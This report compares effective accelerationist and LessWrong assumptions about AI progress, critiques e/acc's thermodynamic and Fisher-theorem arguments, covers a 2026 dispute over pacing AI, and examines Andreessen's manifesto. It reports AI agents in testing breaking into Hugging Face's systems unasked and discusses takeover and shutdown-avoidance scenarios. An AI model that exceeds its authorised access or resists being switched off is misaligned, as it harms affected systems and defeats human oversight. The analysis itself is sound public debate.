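# What effective accelerationists and LessWrong writers assume about AI progress, and how their public critics answer

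## The two schools and what each assumes about AI progress

Effective accelerationism (e/acc) is a movement that began on Twitter in 2022. Its members want people to develop technology, especially artificial intelligence, as fast as possible. LessWrong is a web forum that opened in 2009 and became a meeting place for people who fear that AI much smarter than humans would escape human control and kill everyone. In this report, "LessWrong writers" means people who argue this on the forum or at the blogs and institutes around it. They disagree constantly among themselves.

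Although the two schools trade insults, most members of both expect AI to transform the world soon, and both think intelligence can grow far past the human level. Effective accelerationists want everyone to hurry while LessWrong writers want everyone to slow down, because they differ on a small set of assumptions about how AI progress works. Critics outside both schools have challenged nearly all of the schools' assumptions, including the shared ones.

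### LessWrong and its neighbours

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught theorist, supplied most of the school's founding ideas. In 2000 he co-founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, hoping to bring about superintelligence (AI far better than the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks) quickly, but he then lost confidence that this would end well. The institute turned to the risks in 2005, according to The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back*. In 2006 Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson started Overcoming Bias, the blog that LessWrong grew out of. Shapira notes in *Is an AI Bubble Bursting?* that a 2008 debate between the two men gave the community "foom", its slang word for a sudden leap in AI ability.

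LessWrong writers argue that an AI's skill at reaching goals doesn't determine which goals it has, and that nobody knows how to give it exactly the goals people would want. They worry that an AI pursuing the wrong goals far too skilfully for people to resist would have strong reason to get people out of its way. They call the work of preventing this "alignment".

The school overlaps with effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and then do it. EA began with global poverty, and many of its members later turned to threats to humanity's whole future. Texas Public Radio's *The AI safety debate is confusing*, an NPR guide, describes a rough division of labour in which effective altruists pay for safety research while others do the research and lobby for regulation. The circles are small. Holden Karnofsky, for example, founded the EA funder now named Coefficient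 Giving and works at the AI company Anthropic. His wife is an Anthropic co-founder and the sister of its chief executive.

### E/acc and its ancestors

In May 2022 an anonymous Twitter user, Beff Jezos, announced effective accelerationism, and four pseudonymous authors published a newsletter about it. The name is a jab at effective altruism. Jezos has admitted that the announcement was a bit of a "shitpost", but in July Jezos and bayeslord (2022) followed it with the more earnest *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*. They ground the movement in thermodynamics, and their politics in the claim that society is too complicated for anyone at the top to observe or predict. Competition, they argue, will therefore find good uses for a new technology better than a regulator can. They borrow from population genetics the idea that a population adapts faster the more its members vary, and argue that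 regulation slows adaptation by making firms more alike. Left alone, the process heads towards a limit they call the "technocapital singularity".

The movement spread when investors such as Marc Andreessen and Garry Tan put "e/acc" in their profiles. Andreessen later wrote a manifesto in much the same spirit. In December 2023, Forbes revealed that Guillaume Verdon, a Canadian physicist who had worked on quantum computing at Google, ran the Beff Jezos account. Verdon had also co-founded Extropic, a company that designs AI hardware, so he has a financial interest in AI progress as well as a philosophical one.

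The British philosopher Nick Land had already used the word "accelerationism" for the view that capitalism is an autonomous force remaking society, and that intensifying it would break up the existing order, perhaps humanity included. In a footnote, Jezos and bayeslord credit Land with the idea that capitalism is itself a form of intelligence. Unlike Land, who has expressed support for e/acc, they promise that the process will turn out well for conscious life, human or machine. Turing Church's *Effective accelerationism (e/acc) is good* traces the movement to the extropian mailing lists, where technological optimists had long discussed mind uploading, nanotechnology and settling space.

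### Four terms

*Timelines* are forecasts of when AI will reach a stated level, usually artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that can do most cognitive work at least as well as people. Definitions of AGI vary, and the forecast dates vary with them. Prakash Narayanan, a technology commentator who used to have e/acc in his profile, has a short timeline. He told Shapira in *There’s ZERO Chance of AI Doom By 2050* that he expects AI to be improving itself within a year.

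*Takeoff* is the period between roughly human-level AI and superintelligence. If a laboratory had an AI as able as a good human researcher in January 2030, takeoff would be fast if superintelligence arrived by that Christmas and slow if it took until 2050. Someone can consistently expect AGI to arrive late and takeoff to be fast, or the reverse.

*Recursive self-improvement* means AI doing the research that produces better AI, which then does that research better. Anthropic's model Claude already writes more than 80% of the code the company merges into its systems, a figure repeated in Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Claude cannot yet build its own successor without people, so the process is only partly automated.

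An *intelligence explosion* is recursive self-improvement strong enough that progress keeps speeding up. Suppose one generation of AI takes 12 months to produce the next, that one takes 6, and the one after takes 3. If the halving never stopped, every later generation would arrive within 24 months of the start. Now suppose each generation does research twice as fast but the remaining problems are twice as hard. Every step would still take 12 months, so progress would not speed up. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, reported in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. A speedup that stayed at twofold would matter a great deal, but it would not be an intelligence explosion, which requires the speedup to keep growing.

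### The assumptions side by side

Jezos and bayeslord gave no dates or speeds, so the e/acc column is vaguer in places than its neighbour.

| Question | E/acc | LessWrong writers | Agreement and internal splits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can anyone steer AI progress? | Not well from the top. Markets adapt better than planners. | Yes, with difficulty. Governments and companies could slow or stop the most advanced work. | The schools disagree. LessWrong writers split over how far to go: a slower pace, a negotiated pause or a ban. |
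| How soon does AGI come? | Soon, with no agreed date. | Soon on the best-known forecasts, within years. | Broad agreement. LessWrong writers differ from one another by a decade or more. |
| How fast is takeoff? | Growth accelerates across the whole economy. | Yudkowsky expects a sudden jump. Others, such as the researcher Paul Christiano, expect years of visible change. | The widest split inside LessWrong. |
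| Can one project pull far ahead? | No. Rivals and costs hold each one back. | Yes, if takeoff is sudden; less likely if it is gradual. | The schools mostly disagree. LessWrong writers divide along the same line as on takeoff. |
| Is more intelligence good by default? | Yes. | No. A very capable system may have terrible goals. | The schools disagree. Some in e/acc welcome machine successors; others just want better medicine and think a rogue AI very unlikely. |

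The last two rows account for most of the disagreement. Narayanan and Liron Shapira, who hosts the podcast *Doom Debates* and thinks AI may well kill everyone, agree about how quickly the technology is advancing. Yet Narayanan puts the chance of doom by 2050 at "literally zero". He argues that somebody has to pay for every data centre, so a competitive market will stop any single AI from taking control of the future. He also gives a 5% chance that by 2050 every human body will have been discarded for a silicon one, but he does not count that as doom. The two men therefore disagree partly about what would count as a loss, which no measurement of AI progress could settle.

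The e/acc answer about steering contains a tension, because if the universe favours growth and nobody can control it, it isn't obvious why anyone needs to campaign for it. Jezos and bayeslord can reply that regulation only delays growth, and that adaptive societies outcompete static ones in the long run. That may be true, but it offers little reassurance to someone who thinks a single mistake in the short run could be irreversible. The founders don't claim that AI needs no safety work. Bayeslord has called alignment valuable "reliability engineering", which suggests he expects ordinary testing and repair to be enough. LessWrong writers typically doubt there would be a second attempt after a serious failure.

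### Critics

Some critics accept that AI is moving fast but reject what a school wants done about it. Narayanan takes this position on LessWrong. Rao (2026) takes it on e/acc, arguing in *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing* that e/acc's advice works against its own aim, under the motto "Slow AI is smooth AI, smooth AI is fast AI". The dispute with such critics is about what a pause would achieve, who would obey it, and who would gain.

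Other critics deny the fast progress that both schools assume. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor regard AI as a "normal technology" and reject both the utopian and the catastrophic story. The psychologist Steven Pinker doubts that intelligence is a single quantity that can rise without limit. Measurements can support or undermine these objections in a way they can't for critics who only dislike the remedy.

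Another complaint is about the communities themselves. Molly White, in Citation Needed's *Effective obfuscation*, regards both effective altruism and e/acc as a thin philosophical veneer on the technology industry's usual impulses. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024), in *Views on AI aren't binary*, collect the charges that AI ethics researchers bring against the alignment side: a narrow and privileged membership, conflicts of interest, an ideology inherited from transhumanism, and money diverted from addressing harms that AI already causes. Many who make these charges also think the industry exaggerates what its systems can do, but the two complaints need separate answers because a forecaster who belongs to an insular community and owns shares in an AI company can still be right about AI timelines.

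### The dispute of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 8 September Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI, his previous employer, of "gambling with our lives". Four days later Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the whole industry to slow down.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gives two reasons for pacing AI development. AI had been advancing drastically faster since about that summer, he writes, mainly because AI was helping to build AI. And in the Hugging Face attack, a swarm of agents hacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack. He fears that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the internet with a lasting network of hijacked computers, though this is a guess about future capability. He proposes three steps: outside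 evaluators with an employee's access inside every leading company, limits on pace agreed among democratic countries, and then an attempt at a global arrangement. He does not want a halt, and he thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for anyone to learn much from them about controlling strong ones. He also would not let China overtake the United States in the meantime (The Indian Express, *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*).

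Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind backed him, but David Sacks, the former White House adviser on AI, did not. Sacks wrote that companies that fear superintelligence could simply decide among themselves not to build it. The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?* reprinted his reply alongside one from Aidan Gomez, head of the AI company Cohere, who called the plan a cartel. Both complaints are about motive and power and don't address the claim about speed. Karpf (2026), who is not an accelerationist, makes a similar complaint in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreeing that an unrestrained race is dangerous but objecting to letting the racers police themselves. President Trump refused to slow down, and Beijing dismissed the idea as a "Cold War playbook", according to Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.

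The news agency AFP, in eNCA's *Doomers and boosters* (2026), divided the participants into doomers, accelerationists, and big companies proceeding with caution. NPR's more detailed guide separates effective accelerationists from a "tech right" that cares more about American dominance, and also includes "safetyists", effective altruists, AI ethicists, the normal-technology group, and a populist right that distrusts the companies. Neither scheme has a category for LessWrong. Yudkowsky is an effective altruist in NPR's guide and a doomer in AFP's, as is Amodei, though Yudkowsky wants AI development stopped and Amodei runs a company that develops AI. Some of the membership has shifted since. NPR lists OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, among the founders of Leading the Future, a political fund that opposes AI regulation, but he has backed out of a second donation of $25 million, as discussed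 in Shapira's *Trump and the AI Safety Vibe Shift, With Robert Wright*.

On 30 November, Amodei went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He still calls a pause "infeasible and undesirable" but asks for legislation, including a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. Anyone wanting to use a much more capable new model to advance the next generation would have to wait 60 to 90 days, except for safety work (Diario TI, *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*). Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait for itself and postponed training its next model from November to January.

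Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, answered that Amodei had discussed aligning AI at length without addressing how to align the officials who would control the off switch. LessWrong writers complained that Amodei had asked for too little. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) calls even Anthropic's best practices "woefully inadequate". Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China, so no purely domestic law could provide enough time. He wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible and then bargain hard for an international deal. If the talks failed and China kept racing, he would have the United States resume research as slowly as it could without losing.

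## The e/acc argument from thermodynamics

Campaigners for economic growth usually argue that it makes people richer and healthier. Jezos and bayeslord began with physics. Their 2022 *Notes* is a quick list of bullet points, and a reader has to supply some of the joints, but the argument runs roughly like this:

1. When energy flows through matter, the matter tends to rearrange itself so as to capture more of that energy and use it up. Futures in which this has happened are exponentially more probable than the alternatives.
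2. Life, evolution, intelligence and capitalism are all cases of this process.
3. The universe therefore favours futures with larger and smarter civilisations.
4. People should help to bring about whatever the universe favours.
5. Competition among varied firms and ideas does this better than central control.
6. So people should speed up technology, AI included, and resist attempts to hold it back.

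In the second premise, Jezos and bayeslord treat intelligence as a quick form of adaptation, which lets an organism find useful patterns within its own lifetime instead of waiting for evolution. They describe companies and states as "meta-organisms" that compete for resources, and argue that capitalism sends the resources to whichever of them is most useful to civilisation. They never state the fourth premise outright, but they write that e/acc aims to follow the "will of the universe", and without something like premise 4 the list would predict what will happen without recommending any action.

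### The Crooks relation

Free energy is energy that can do work, such as the energy in a charged battery. After a torch drains the battery, all of that energy is still in the room as slight warmth, but it can no longer power a torch. Physicists call this loss of free energy dissipation. They measure it by the rise in entropy, a logarithmic measure of the number of microscopic arrangements that would look the same to an observer.

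The chemist Ilya Prigogine, who won a Nobel Prize in 1977, argued that a strong flow of energy pushes particles into ordered structures that dissipate more of that energy. *Fuel Cuts, Part 2*, an essay from the University of Pennsylvania's environmental humanities programme (PPEH), presents the physicist Jeremy England as Prigogine's successor. England calls the process dissipative adaptation, and Jezos and bayeslord take their first premise from England.

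The mathematics goes back to a result that the physicist Gavin Crooks published in 1999. In simplified form, for a system whose surroundings stay at a constant temperature:

P(A→B) / P(B→A) = exp(Q / k_BT)

Here P(A→B) is the chance that a system in the exact microscopic state A will be in state B after a given time. P(B→A) is the chance of the reverse transition, with every particle's velocity flipped. Q is the heat released into the surroundings on the way from A to B, T is the temperature, and k_B is Boltzmann's constant, which converts temperature into energy. Splitting one molecule of ATP, the fuel of living cells, dissipates about 20 k_BT. A microscopic step that releases that much heat is nearly 500 million times more likely to run forwards than backwards.

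So there really is an exponential in the physics. But Crooks compared a process with its own reverse, and the e/acc argument needs a comparison between two different futures. Dividing the relation for A→B by the relation for A→C gives one:

P(A→B) / P(A→C) = [P(B→A) / P(C→A)] × exp[(Q_AB − Q_AC) / k_BT]

The exponential now favours whichever outcome releases more heat, but the factor in square brackets can outweigh it. For example, an oak table could burn this year or stay intact. Burning would release far more heat, so the exponential strongly favours it. Yet the table nearly always stays intact, because burning needs a spark, and because ash and smoke are so unlikely to turn back into a table that the bracketed factor more than cancels the exponential.

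England later worked out this comparison for outcomes that an observer could tell apart, each covering a vast number of microscopic arrangements. *The predictive power of dissipative adaptation*, a LessWrong post that checks the *Notes* against England's paper, finds no mistake in his derivation. According to the post, four things make an outcome more likely: being closer to thermal equilibrium, being easier to undo (often a sign that it was easier to reach), dissipating more energy on average, and dissipating a consistent amount whichever path the system takes. Only the third supports e/acc, and only when the other three are equal, a condition that Jezos and bayeslord left out. England was more careful. A comment under the post quotes a 2015 paper in which he grants that his idea should seem "too simple an idea to be true" and that reality is more complicated than his account.

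### England's bound on self-replication

England had earlier asked what thermodynamics requires of anything that copies itself. He compared one bacterium in a bath of food with the two bacteria that would probably be there 20 minutes later, and then considered how unlikely it was that the new one would turn back into food. Kolchinsky (2024), in *Thermodynamic dissipation does not bound replicator growth and decay rates*, gives the published form of the result:

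Δs_tot ≥ ln(g / δ)

The growth rate g is how often each replicator copies itself. The decay rate δ is how often a copy reverts to exactly the ingredients that went into it. Δs_tot is the total entropy produced per copy, in units of k_B, counting both the system and its surroundings. If ΔS_int is the part of this that arises inside the system, the average heat released must satisfy

Q / k_BT ≥ ln(g / δ) − ΔS_int

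A fast copier that makes durable copies is hard to run in reverse, and anything hard to reverse has to produce entropy.

The bound can rule out some self-replicators. *Statistical Physics of Self-Replication* (England, 2012) applies it to an RNA molecule that doubles every hour and has a half-life of about four years. The molecule must release at least 7 kilocalories of heat per mole, and the reaction supplies roughly 10, so the bound allows it. DNA lasts tens of millions of years, so to copy itself at the same speed by the same reaction, it would have to release 16 kilocalories per mole, more than the reaction supplies.

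A minimum on the heat that organisms must release doesn't imply that they tend to release more. If two strains of bacteria divide equally fast and one wastes twice as much heat, both satisfy the bound. The wasteful strain gains nothing from the extra heat, and it will probably lose when food runs short. England himself estimated that *E. coli* releases less than three times the minimum heat, and he admired its efficiency.

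More dissipation does raise the ceiling on growth. The mathematical physicist David Ruelle says a replicator that dissipates more heat has the "potential" to grow faster (Ruelle (2015), in *Biology and nonequilibrium*, rederives England's relation by another route). But the ceiling rises very steeply because the bound contains a logarithm. Multiplying the growth rate by a million raises the minimum dissipation by only about 14 k_BT per copy, less than the dissipation from one molecule of ATP. That is negligible for a bacterium, whose food, enzymes and neighbours limit its growth long before the bound does.

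Kolchinsky thinks the bound fails even as a limit on growth and decay rates. He extends England's reasoning to a population of n replicators and gets

σ ≥ ln(g / δ) + ln n

where σ is the entropy produced in making one replicator from its ingredients. The right-hand side rises without limit as the population grows, but σ is a fixed, finite number, so g and δ cannot both be constant. The chemistry explains why. The exact reverse of copying takes two replicators, one of which helps turn the other back into ingredients, so its rate rises with the square of their number. A lone replicator could also revert unaided. But if most replicators disappeared in that way, most would also have to appear in that way, by spontaneous assembly, and then nothing would be replicating.

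Real organisms decay into waste, which is a separate process with its own thermodynamics. Kolchinsky notes that *E. coli* cells die at a rate of about 5 in 10,000 per generation. With that as the decay rate, the bound requires each division to produce at least 7.6 units of entropy, while England estimates that a division produces about 330 billion. England had found a much closer match because, instead of the death rate, he used the chance that all the bonds holding a cell's proteins together would break within one division time, which nobody has observed. Kolchinsky does not dispute the Crooks relation, and he works within the same theory as England. But his objection means that the best-known equation linking dissipation to replication cannot explain why fast replicators succeed, let alone why companies do.

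### Mercury and the black holes

Even if the first premise were true, and matter did drift towards whatever dissipates most, it wouldn't follow that the universe favours civilisations. *The predictive power of dissipative adaptation* compares the Earth with Mercury, which is lifeless. Mercury is much smaller but much closer to the Sun, so the two planets receive and dissipate roughly the same total amount of solar energy. A planet doesn't need life to dissipate energy, because sunlight that lands on rock turns into heat anyway. Plants may absorb some light that pale ground would have reflected, so life can raise the total a little.

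The comparison is worse for e/acc at the scale of the whole universe. England's theory applies to systems driven by an outside source of energy, and as far as anyone knows, the universe has no such source. Living things also account for little of its entropy. *The predictive power of dissipative adaptation* cites estimates that supermassive black holes contain about 25 orders of magnitude more entropy than all the stars. Dropping a tonne of bacterial food into a black hole would produce far more entropy than feeding it to bacteria, so if the universe has a will to increase entropy, black holes would serve it better than life does.

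Verdon's more recent statements avoid this objection, though they have a drawback. Manifold's *Beff Jezos and Effective Accelerationism* is a 2026 interview in which Steve Hsu, a theoretical physicist who largely agrees with Verdon, and two documentary makers question him at length. In it, Verdon talks less about producing entropy and more about capturing free energy and persisting. He measures a form of life by how much energy it uses to maintain itself and how long it lasts. He measures a civilisation by its place on the Kardashev scale, which ranks civilisations by how much energy they capture, so a black hole swallowing a tonne of agar does not count.

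But a theorem about dissipation doesn't support a trend in something else. The new measure also depends on a criterion from outside physics. The Sun has burned free energy on a gigantic scale for more than four billion years, which would make it highly moral by this measure. Hsu excludes such cases by specifying that the energy must do "non-trivial things", not just take part in natural processes, and Verdon accepts his summary. That is sensible, but no equation defines "non-trivial", so a person has to decide what counts. Critics have only an outline of the theory to examine so far. Verdon told Manifold that he hopes to set it out in peer-reviewed papers with followers of the neuroscientist Karl Friston, who holds that living things survive by predicting their surroundings well enough to avoid nasty surprises.

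### Fisher's theorem and the case for variance

The fifth premise has a better mathematical pedigree. Jezos and bayeslord take it from the biologist Ronald Fisher's fundamental theorem of natural selection, which in its simplest form is easy to prove. Let p_i be the share of a population that belongs to type i, and f_i the rate at which that type grows. The average growth rate is f̄ = Σ p_i f_i. A type that grows faster than average gains share in proportion to its lead:

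dp_i/dt = p_i (f_i − f̄)

Multiplying by f_i and adding up over all the types gives

df̄/dt = Σ p_i (f_i − f̄)² = Var(f)

The average growth rate therefore rises at a speed equal to the variance. If half the firms in an industry grow by 2% a year and half by 4%, the average is 3%, and it slowly rises as the faster firms take over. If the rates are 0% and 6%, the average is again 3%, but the variance and the initial speed of improvement are both nine times as large. Once only the fast firms remain, there is no variance, and improvement stops until somebody tries something new. This is a fair argument for letting people experiment.

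Fisher's theorem is a weak argument against regulating AI. Its proof assumes that each type's growth rate stays fixed and that offspring resemble their parents. Jezos and bayeslord want variety chiefly because circumstances change. That is a good reason to hedge, but it isn't what Fisher proved. "Fitness" here also means only growth, so a computer virus that spreads quickly counts as fit.

The larger difficulty is that selection works by removing failures. When a restaurant goes bankrupt, the others survive and may learn from it, but nobody would be left to learn from an experiment that destroyed the whole population. Hsu made a similar point to Verdon, saying that people worried about AI would happily accept as much variance as they could get if somebody first cut the risk of the worst outcomes for humans. Verdon replied that this is impossible because the same unpredictable extremes produce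 disruptive inventions.

Drug regulators keep many poisons off the market without keeping off the best medicines, though they delay some of those. Verdon therefore needs a reason to think that in AI the dangerous experiments are also the valuable ones. He may be right. Many LessWrong writers agree with him on this, since they expect the same superintelligence to be capable of curing every disease or killing everyone, and this is why they want to wait.

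His politics have softened a little since 2022. He told Manifold that he used to want no centralisation at all but now thinks some balance is necessary. He argues that since very little information reaches the top of a society, the top should send few instructions down, much as a central bank sets one interest rate and leaves the rest to companies. He thinks AI might benefit from some regulation of that sort, but he likes none of the current proposals and wants no regulation until people understand how the technology works. This is an old argument about how little planners know. It doesn't depend on thermodynamics, so it deserves an answer even from readers who think the physics is nonsense.

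### Whether anyone should obey the universe

Even if the whole trend is real, it doesn't follow that anybody should help it along. Philosophers call this the gap between "is" and "ought", because facts about what happens don't, on their own, entail that it is good. For most of history nature killed a large share of children in infancy, as *The predictive power of dissipative adaptation* points out, and people were right to interfere. A reader made the same point in a comment on the *Notes*, imagining a doctor who declines to treat a woman's cancer because it is the will of the universe that she die and nourish younger organisms.

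Verdon responds by attacking the rival standard. He says effective altruists want to maximise pleasure and minimise suffering, though he admits he isn't sure they all do. He considers pleasure and pain to be rough signals that evolution gave us about our chances of survival, with pain indicating danger. He would rather aim directly at what these signals track, which is persistence. He argues that persistence and energy can be measured, and complains that suffering is not an objective quantity in physics.

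This doesn't close the gap. If pain evolved as a warning of danger, that would explain why people feel it, but it wouldn't show that the danger matters and the agony doesn't. A dentist who withheld anaesthetic because the procedure was safe would be wrong, because the pain matters even when there is no danger. The fact that physicists can measure something, such as humidity, also doesn't make it worth having more of.

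Verdon doesn't really keep to his own standard, either. When he explains why AI is worth building, he talks about longer lives, better health and a higher quality of life, and he wants to avoid "unnecessary suffering" along the way. Asked to imagine a world government with a monopoly on powerful AI, he said he would rather die than let it happen. He also objects on grounds of survival, saying that such a society would stagnate and eventually be destroyed by an asteroid. But his willingness to die is easier to explain by a love of freedom than by a belief that survival is the measure of value.

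E/acc could also reply that people have no choice. In the same interview, Verdon calls progress "inevitable" and says that nobody has the power to stop it. The LessWrong post answers that somebody who falls out of an aeroplane can't choose whether to obey gravity. If people can choose whether to follow the will of the universe, it isn't a law like gravity.

This is more than a debating point because much of the Manifold interview concerns human choice. Verdon believes in "hyperstition", the idea that a belief can bring about the future it describes, and accuses the people he calls doomers of bringing on disaster by dwelling on it. He says the world is far easier to steer than most people realise, and he credits e/acc with preventing the over-regulation of AI, "at least for now". All this may be true, but if a few people on Twitter could change AI policy, then presumably aLessWrong-sized group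 in Berkeley could too.

Verdon can still defend most of his position with the weaker claim in the *Notes* that adaptive societies outcompete static ones. He calls this "accelerate or die", and it is a serious argument, because a country that stopped developing AI while others continued might well end up weak. But the argument requires that some competitor continues, and LessWrong writers who want a global treaty want to remove that condition. Verdon replies that China would cheat and that some rebellious group would always carry on in a basement. Those are claims about enforcement, which one would check by finding out how visible a large data centre is, and the second law of thermodynamics has no bearing on them.

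### Who lives in the favoured future

Jezos and bayeslord deliberately left any mention of human beings out of the six premises. They profess no particular loyalty to biological life, and they expect minds to move into other materials to spread to the stars. They compare attachment to the human form with the belief that the Sun goes round the Earth.

Their critics reply that the winning replicator might be worthless. *The predictive power of dissipative adaptation* raises the possibility of a "mindless paperclipper", the stock LessWrong example of an AI that converts everything it can reach into paperclips, and which would capture enormous amounts of free energy. The *Notes* offer a partial answer, that unconscious "zombie" intelligences would be at a thermodynamic disadvantage because consciousness appears naturally once intelligence is large and complicated enough. If so, the future would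 at least contain conscious beings, though a conscious paperclipper would still be a bad outcome. But Jezos and bayeslord give no argument for the claim, and neither Crooks's nor England's equations include a term for experience.

In 2026 Verdon says more frankly than before that people who stay as they are will gradually become unfit and die out. Others may use AI to re-engineer their genes, or merge with machines, and some machines will have no tie to humans at all. He expects all of these outcomes and says he is at peace with them. He also wants humans and machines to learn to look after each other's interests, and he thinks the most likely cause of a war between them is humans threatening to bomb data centres.

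Verdon sees little to fear from the machines themselves for now, because they did not evolve as we did and have little or no interest in surviving. They start up, read their notes, do some work and shut down. This is a reasonable reply to people who expect AI to have the drives of an evolved animal. It doesn't address the usual LessWrong worry that an AI with almost any goal has a reason to avoid being switched off before it reaches that goal. It also fits poorly with his theory that every system that lasts has come to act in ways that make it last. He concedes that machines may start to care about persisting. If they do, his theory would predict competition, and his hope for humans would rest on a rough balance of power among many owners of AI. This is why he argues for open-source models and widely distributed computing power.

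### AGI as a "coordinate singularity"

The 2022 *Notes* describe a hoped-for "technocapital singularity" but don't specify how abruptly it might arrive. Verdon now explains his view of how abrupt it might be with a comparison from black hole physics.

Verdon told Manifold that AGI is a coordinate singularity, a place where a map breaks down although the territory is normal. For example, all the lines of longitude meet at the North Pole, so a traveller standing there has no particular longitude, but the ground itself is ordinary. Similarly, an object falling into a black hole seems to a distant observer to slow down and never quite cross the horizon, although the object itself crosses smoothly. In his view, people have mapped intelligence around human abilities, so the point where machines match humans looks like a limit. He expects those who live through it to find it smooth, and he expects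 much more progress afterwards, starting with competent robots, then a real command of biology, and then control of matter at the quantum scale.

So he rejects the idea that an AI that reached human level would improve itself beyond recognition overnight. He says people who believed this had not understood optimisation theory or the thermodynamic limits on computing. He also expects an electricity shortage to stall progress for a while, because the world can build only so many reactors to power its chips, until a new kind of hardware restarts it.

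Verdon is right that "human level" is an arbitrary line, and that a machine could pass it in some skills years before others. But smooth progress can still be fast, and it can still end in disaster. The black hole is also a risky comparison for an optimist, because it closely resembles what LessWrong writers fear. Nothing that crosses the horizon returns, however uneventful the crossing, and Verdon himself mentions that there is a real singularity further in.

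His own figures weaken the argument that thermodynamic limits will slow an AI takeoff. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, and he estimates that a leading AI model needs orders of magnitude more. He expects engineers to close much of that gap within a decade, and he speaks of getting 10,000 times more intelligence per watt from the kind of chip his company is developing. If he is partly right, today's machines are far from the physical limits, and energy will do little to slow a takeoff once the new chips arrive. A power shortage would limit how much computing the world can do, but a better program could still achieve more with the computers that already exist.

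## Andreessen's manifesto and Buterin's reply

Marc Andreessen gives much the same advice as Jezos and bayeslord, but he argues for it mostly from economics. He created Mosaic, the first widely used web browser, and co-founded Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), a venture capital firm that invests heavily in AI. In two essays from 2023, he assumes that faster technology is good by default and that nobody can or should choose its direction. Vitalik Buterin, who created the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, replied in *My techno-optimism* (November 2023). He accepts nearly everything Andreessen says about the benefits of past technology, but he thinks the direction of technology matters as much as its speed.

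### Andreessen's two essays

Andreessen published *Why AI Will Save the World* in June 2023. He argues that human intelligence produced nearly everything that makes modern life better than life in the past, so machines that add to it should produce much more. Shin (2023) describes the future Andreessen envisions as a utopia of shared wealth and enormous productivity, and Fortune (2023) lists new medicines, space exploration and protection from climate change among the benefits.

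He then responds to five fears: that AI will kill everyone, ruin society, take all the jobs, make inequality much worse, or help bad people do bad things. His answers to the economic fears are fairly standard. He argues that cheaper production leaves people with money to spend on other things, which creates new jobs, and that a company that owns a powerful technology makes the most money by selling it to everybody. He says the law already forbids most misuse, and that governments and companies should use AI to strengthen society's defences. Buterin later built a philosophy on a similar idea about defence.

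Andreessen is much more dismissive of the idea of an AI takeover. According to Aktagon's summary, *Why AI Will Save the World* (2026), he describes AI as mathematics and code that people own and control, and says it is no more likely than a toaster to become sentient. Like Verdon, he adds that AI has no evolved drive to survive. He also complains that people who predict doom can't say what observation would prove them wrong.

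The LessWrong argument, though, doesn't depend on the machine being alive. A chess program will take an opponent's queen without having any feelings about winning. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were mathematics and code owned by OpenAI, and whether they were sentient made no difference to the effect on Hugging Face. Andreessen's complaint about testability was fairer in 2023, when AI systems did little on their own that could count as evidence either way. The attack fell far short of a takeover, but it is evidence against the idea that owning a program is enough to control it.

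*The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* followed on 16 October. It contains about 108 statements in 5,200 words, according to Kris Yotam's wiki, and most of them are closer to a creed than an essay. Andreessen writes that economies can grow only by adding people, using more natural resources or improving technology. Because many populations are shrinking and resources are limited, he argues, lasting growth has to come from technology. He says markets supply it through the "techno-capital machine", a term he borrows from Nick Land. The passage that Gizmodo quotes describes a loop in which specialisation and trade make goods cheaper, buyers have money left over, and entrepreneurs put more people and machines to work on whatever the buyers want next. Andreessen expects the loop to continue for ever because he believes human wants are endless.

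Andreessen concludes that any slowdown in AI will cost lives, because AI could prevent deaths from disease, car crashes and much else. He calls the deaths that a delayed AI would have prevented "a form of murder".

"Murder" is a wild exaggeration, but delaying AI could lead to many deaths. About 60 million people die each year. Suppose advanced AI would prevent a tenth of those deaths, so that a year's delay means 6 million more people die. If the same delay lowered the chance of AI killing everyone by just a tenth of a percentage point, it would save 8 million of the roughly 8 billion people alive today, on average, and would be worth it. If that chance is already zero, or if delay does nothing to lower it, the 6 million die for no reason. So Andreessen needs to be almost certain that AI won't take over, or he needs an argument that waiting wouldn't help. *The Technology Bucket Error* makes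 a similar point about optimism in general. Someone can expect a 90% chance of amazing abundance from AI and still find the other 10% far too high, because a mistake with AI would be much harder to reverse than a mistake with most technologies.

### Whether markets choose the right inventions

Gizmodo dismisses the manifesto as bad libertarian economics with no substance. Pixel Envy's *Marc Andreessen's 'Techno-Optimist Manifesto'* complains that its absolutist language leaves no room for disagreement or fact-checking. Andreessen gives a list of people to read instead of endnotes, including Jezos and bayeslord. When the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published counterarguments, Andreessen blocked him on Twitter.

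Andreessen does have an argument, the loop, and the history of the last two centuries supports much of it. But the loop explains only why market economies produce more, and he uses it to argue that they produce the right things.

One figure that Andreessen cites weakens his own argument. The economist William Nordhaus estimated that inventors capture only about 2% of the value of their inventions, with the rest going to everybody else, and Andreessen takes this as proof of how generous technology is. But at that rate, an invention that would cost $5 billion to develop and be worth $100 billion to the world would earn its inventor only $2 billion, so no sensible investor would pay for it. Another invention might cost $1 billion, earn $2 billion and do $50 billion of damage to strangers, and somebody would build it unless the law made them pay for the damage.

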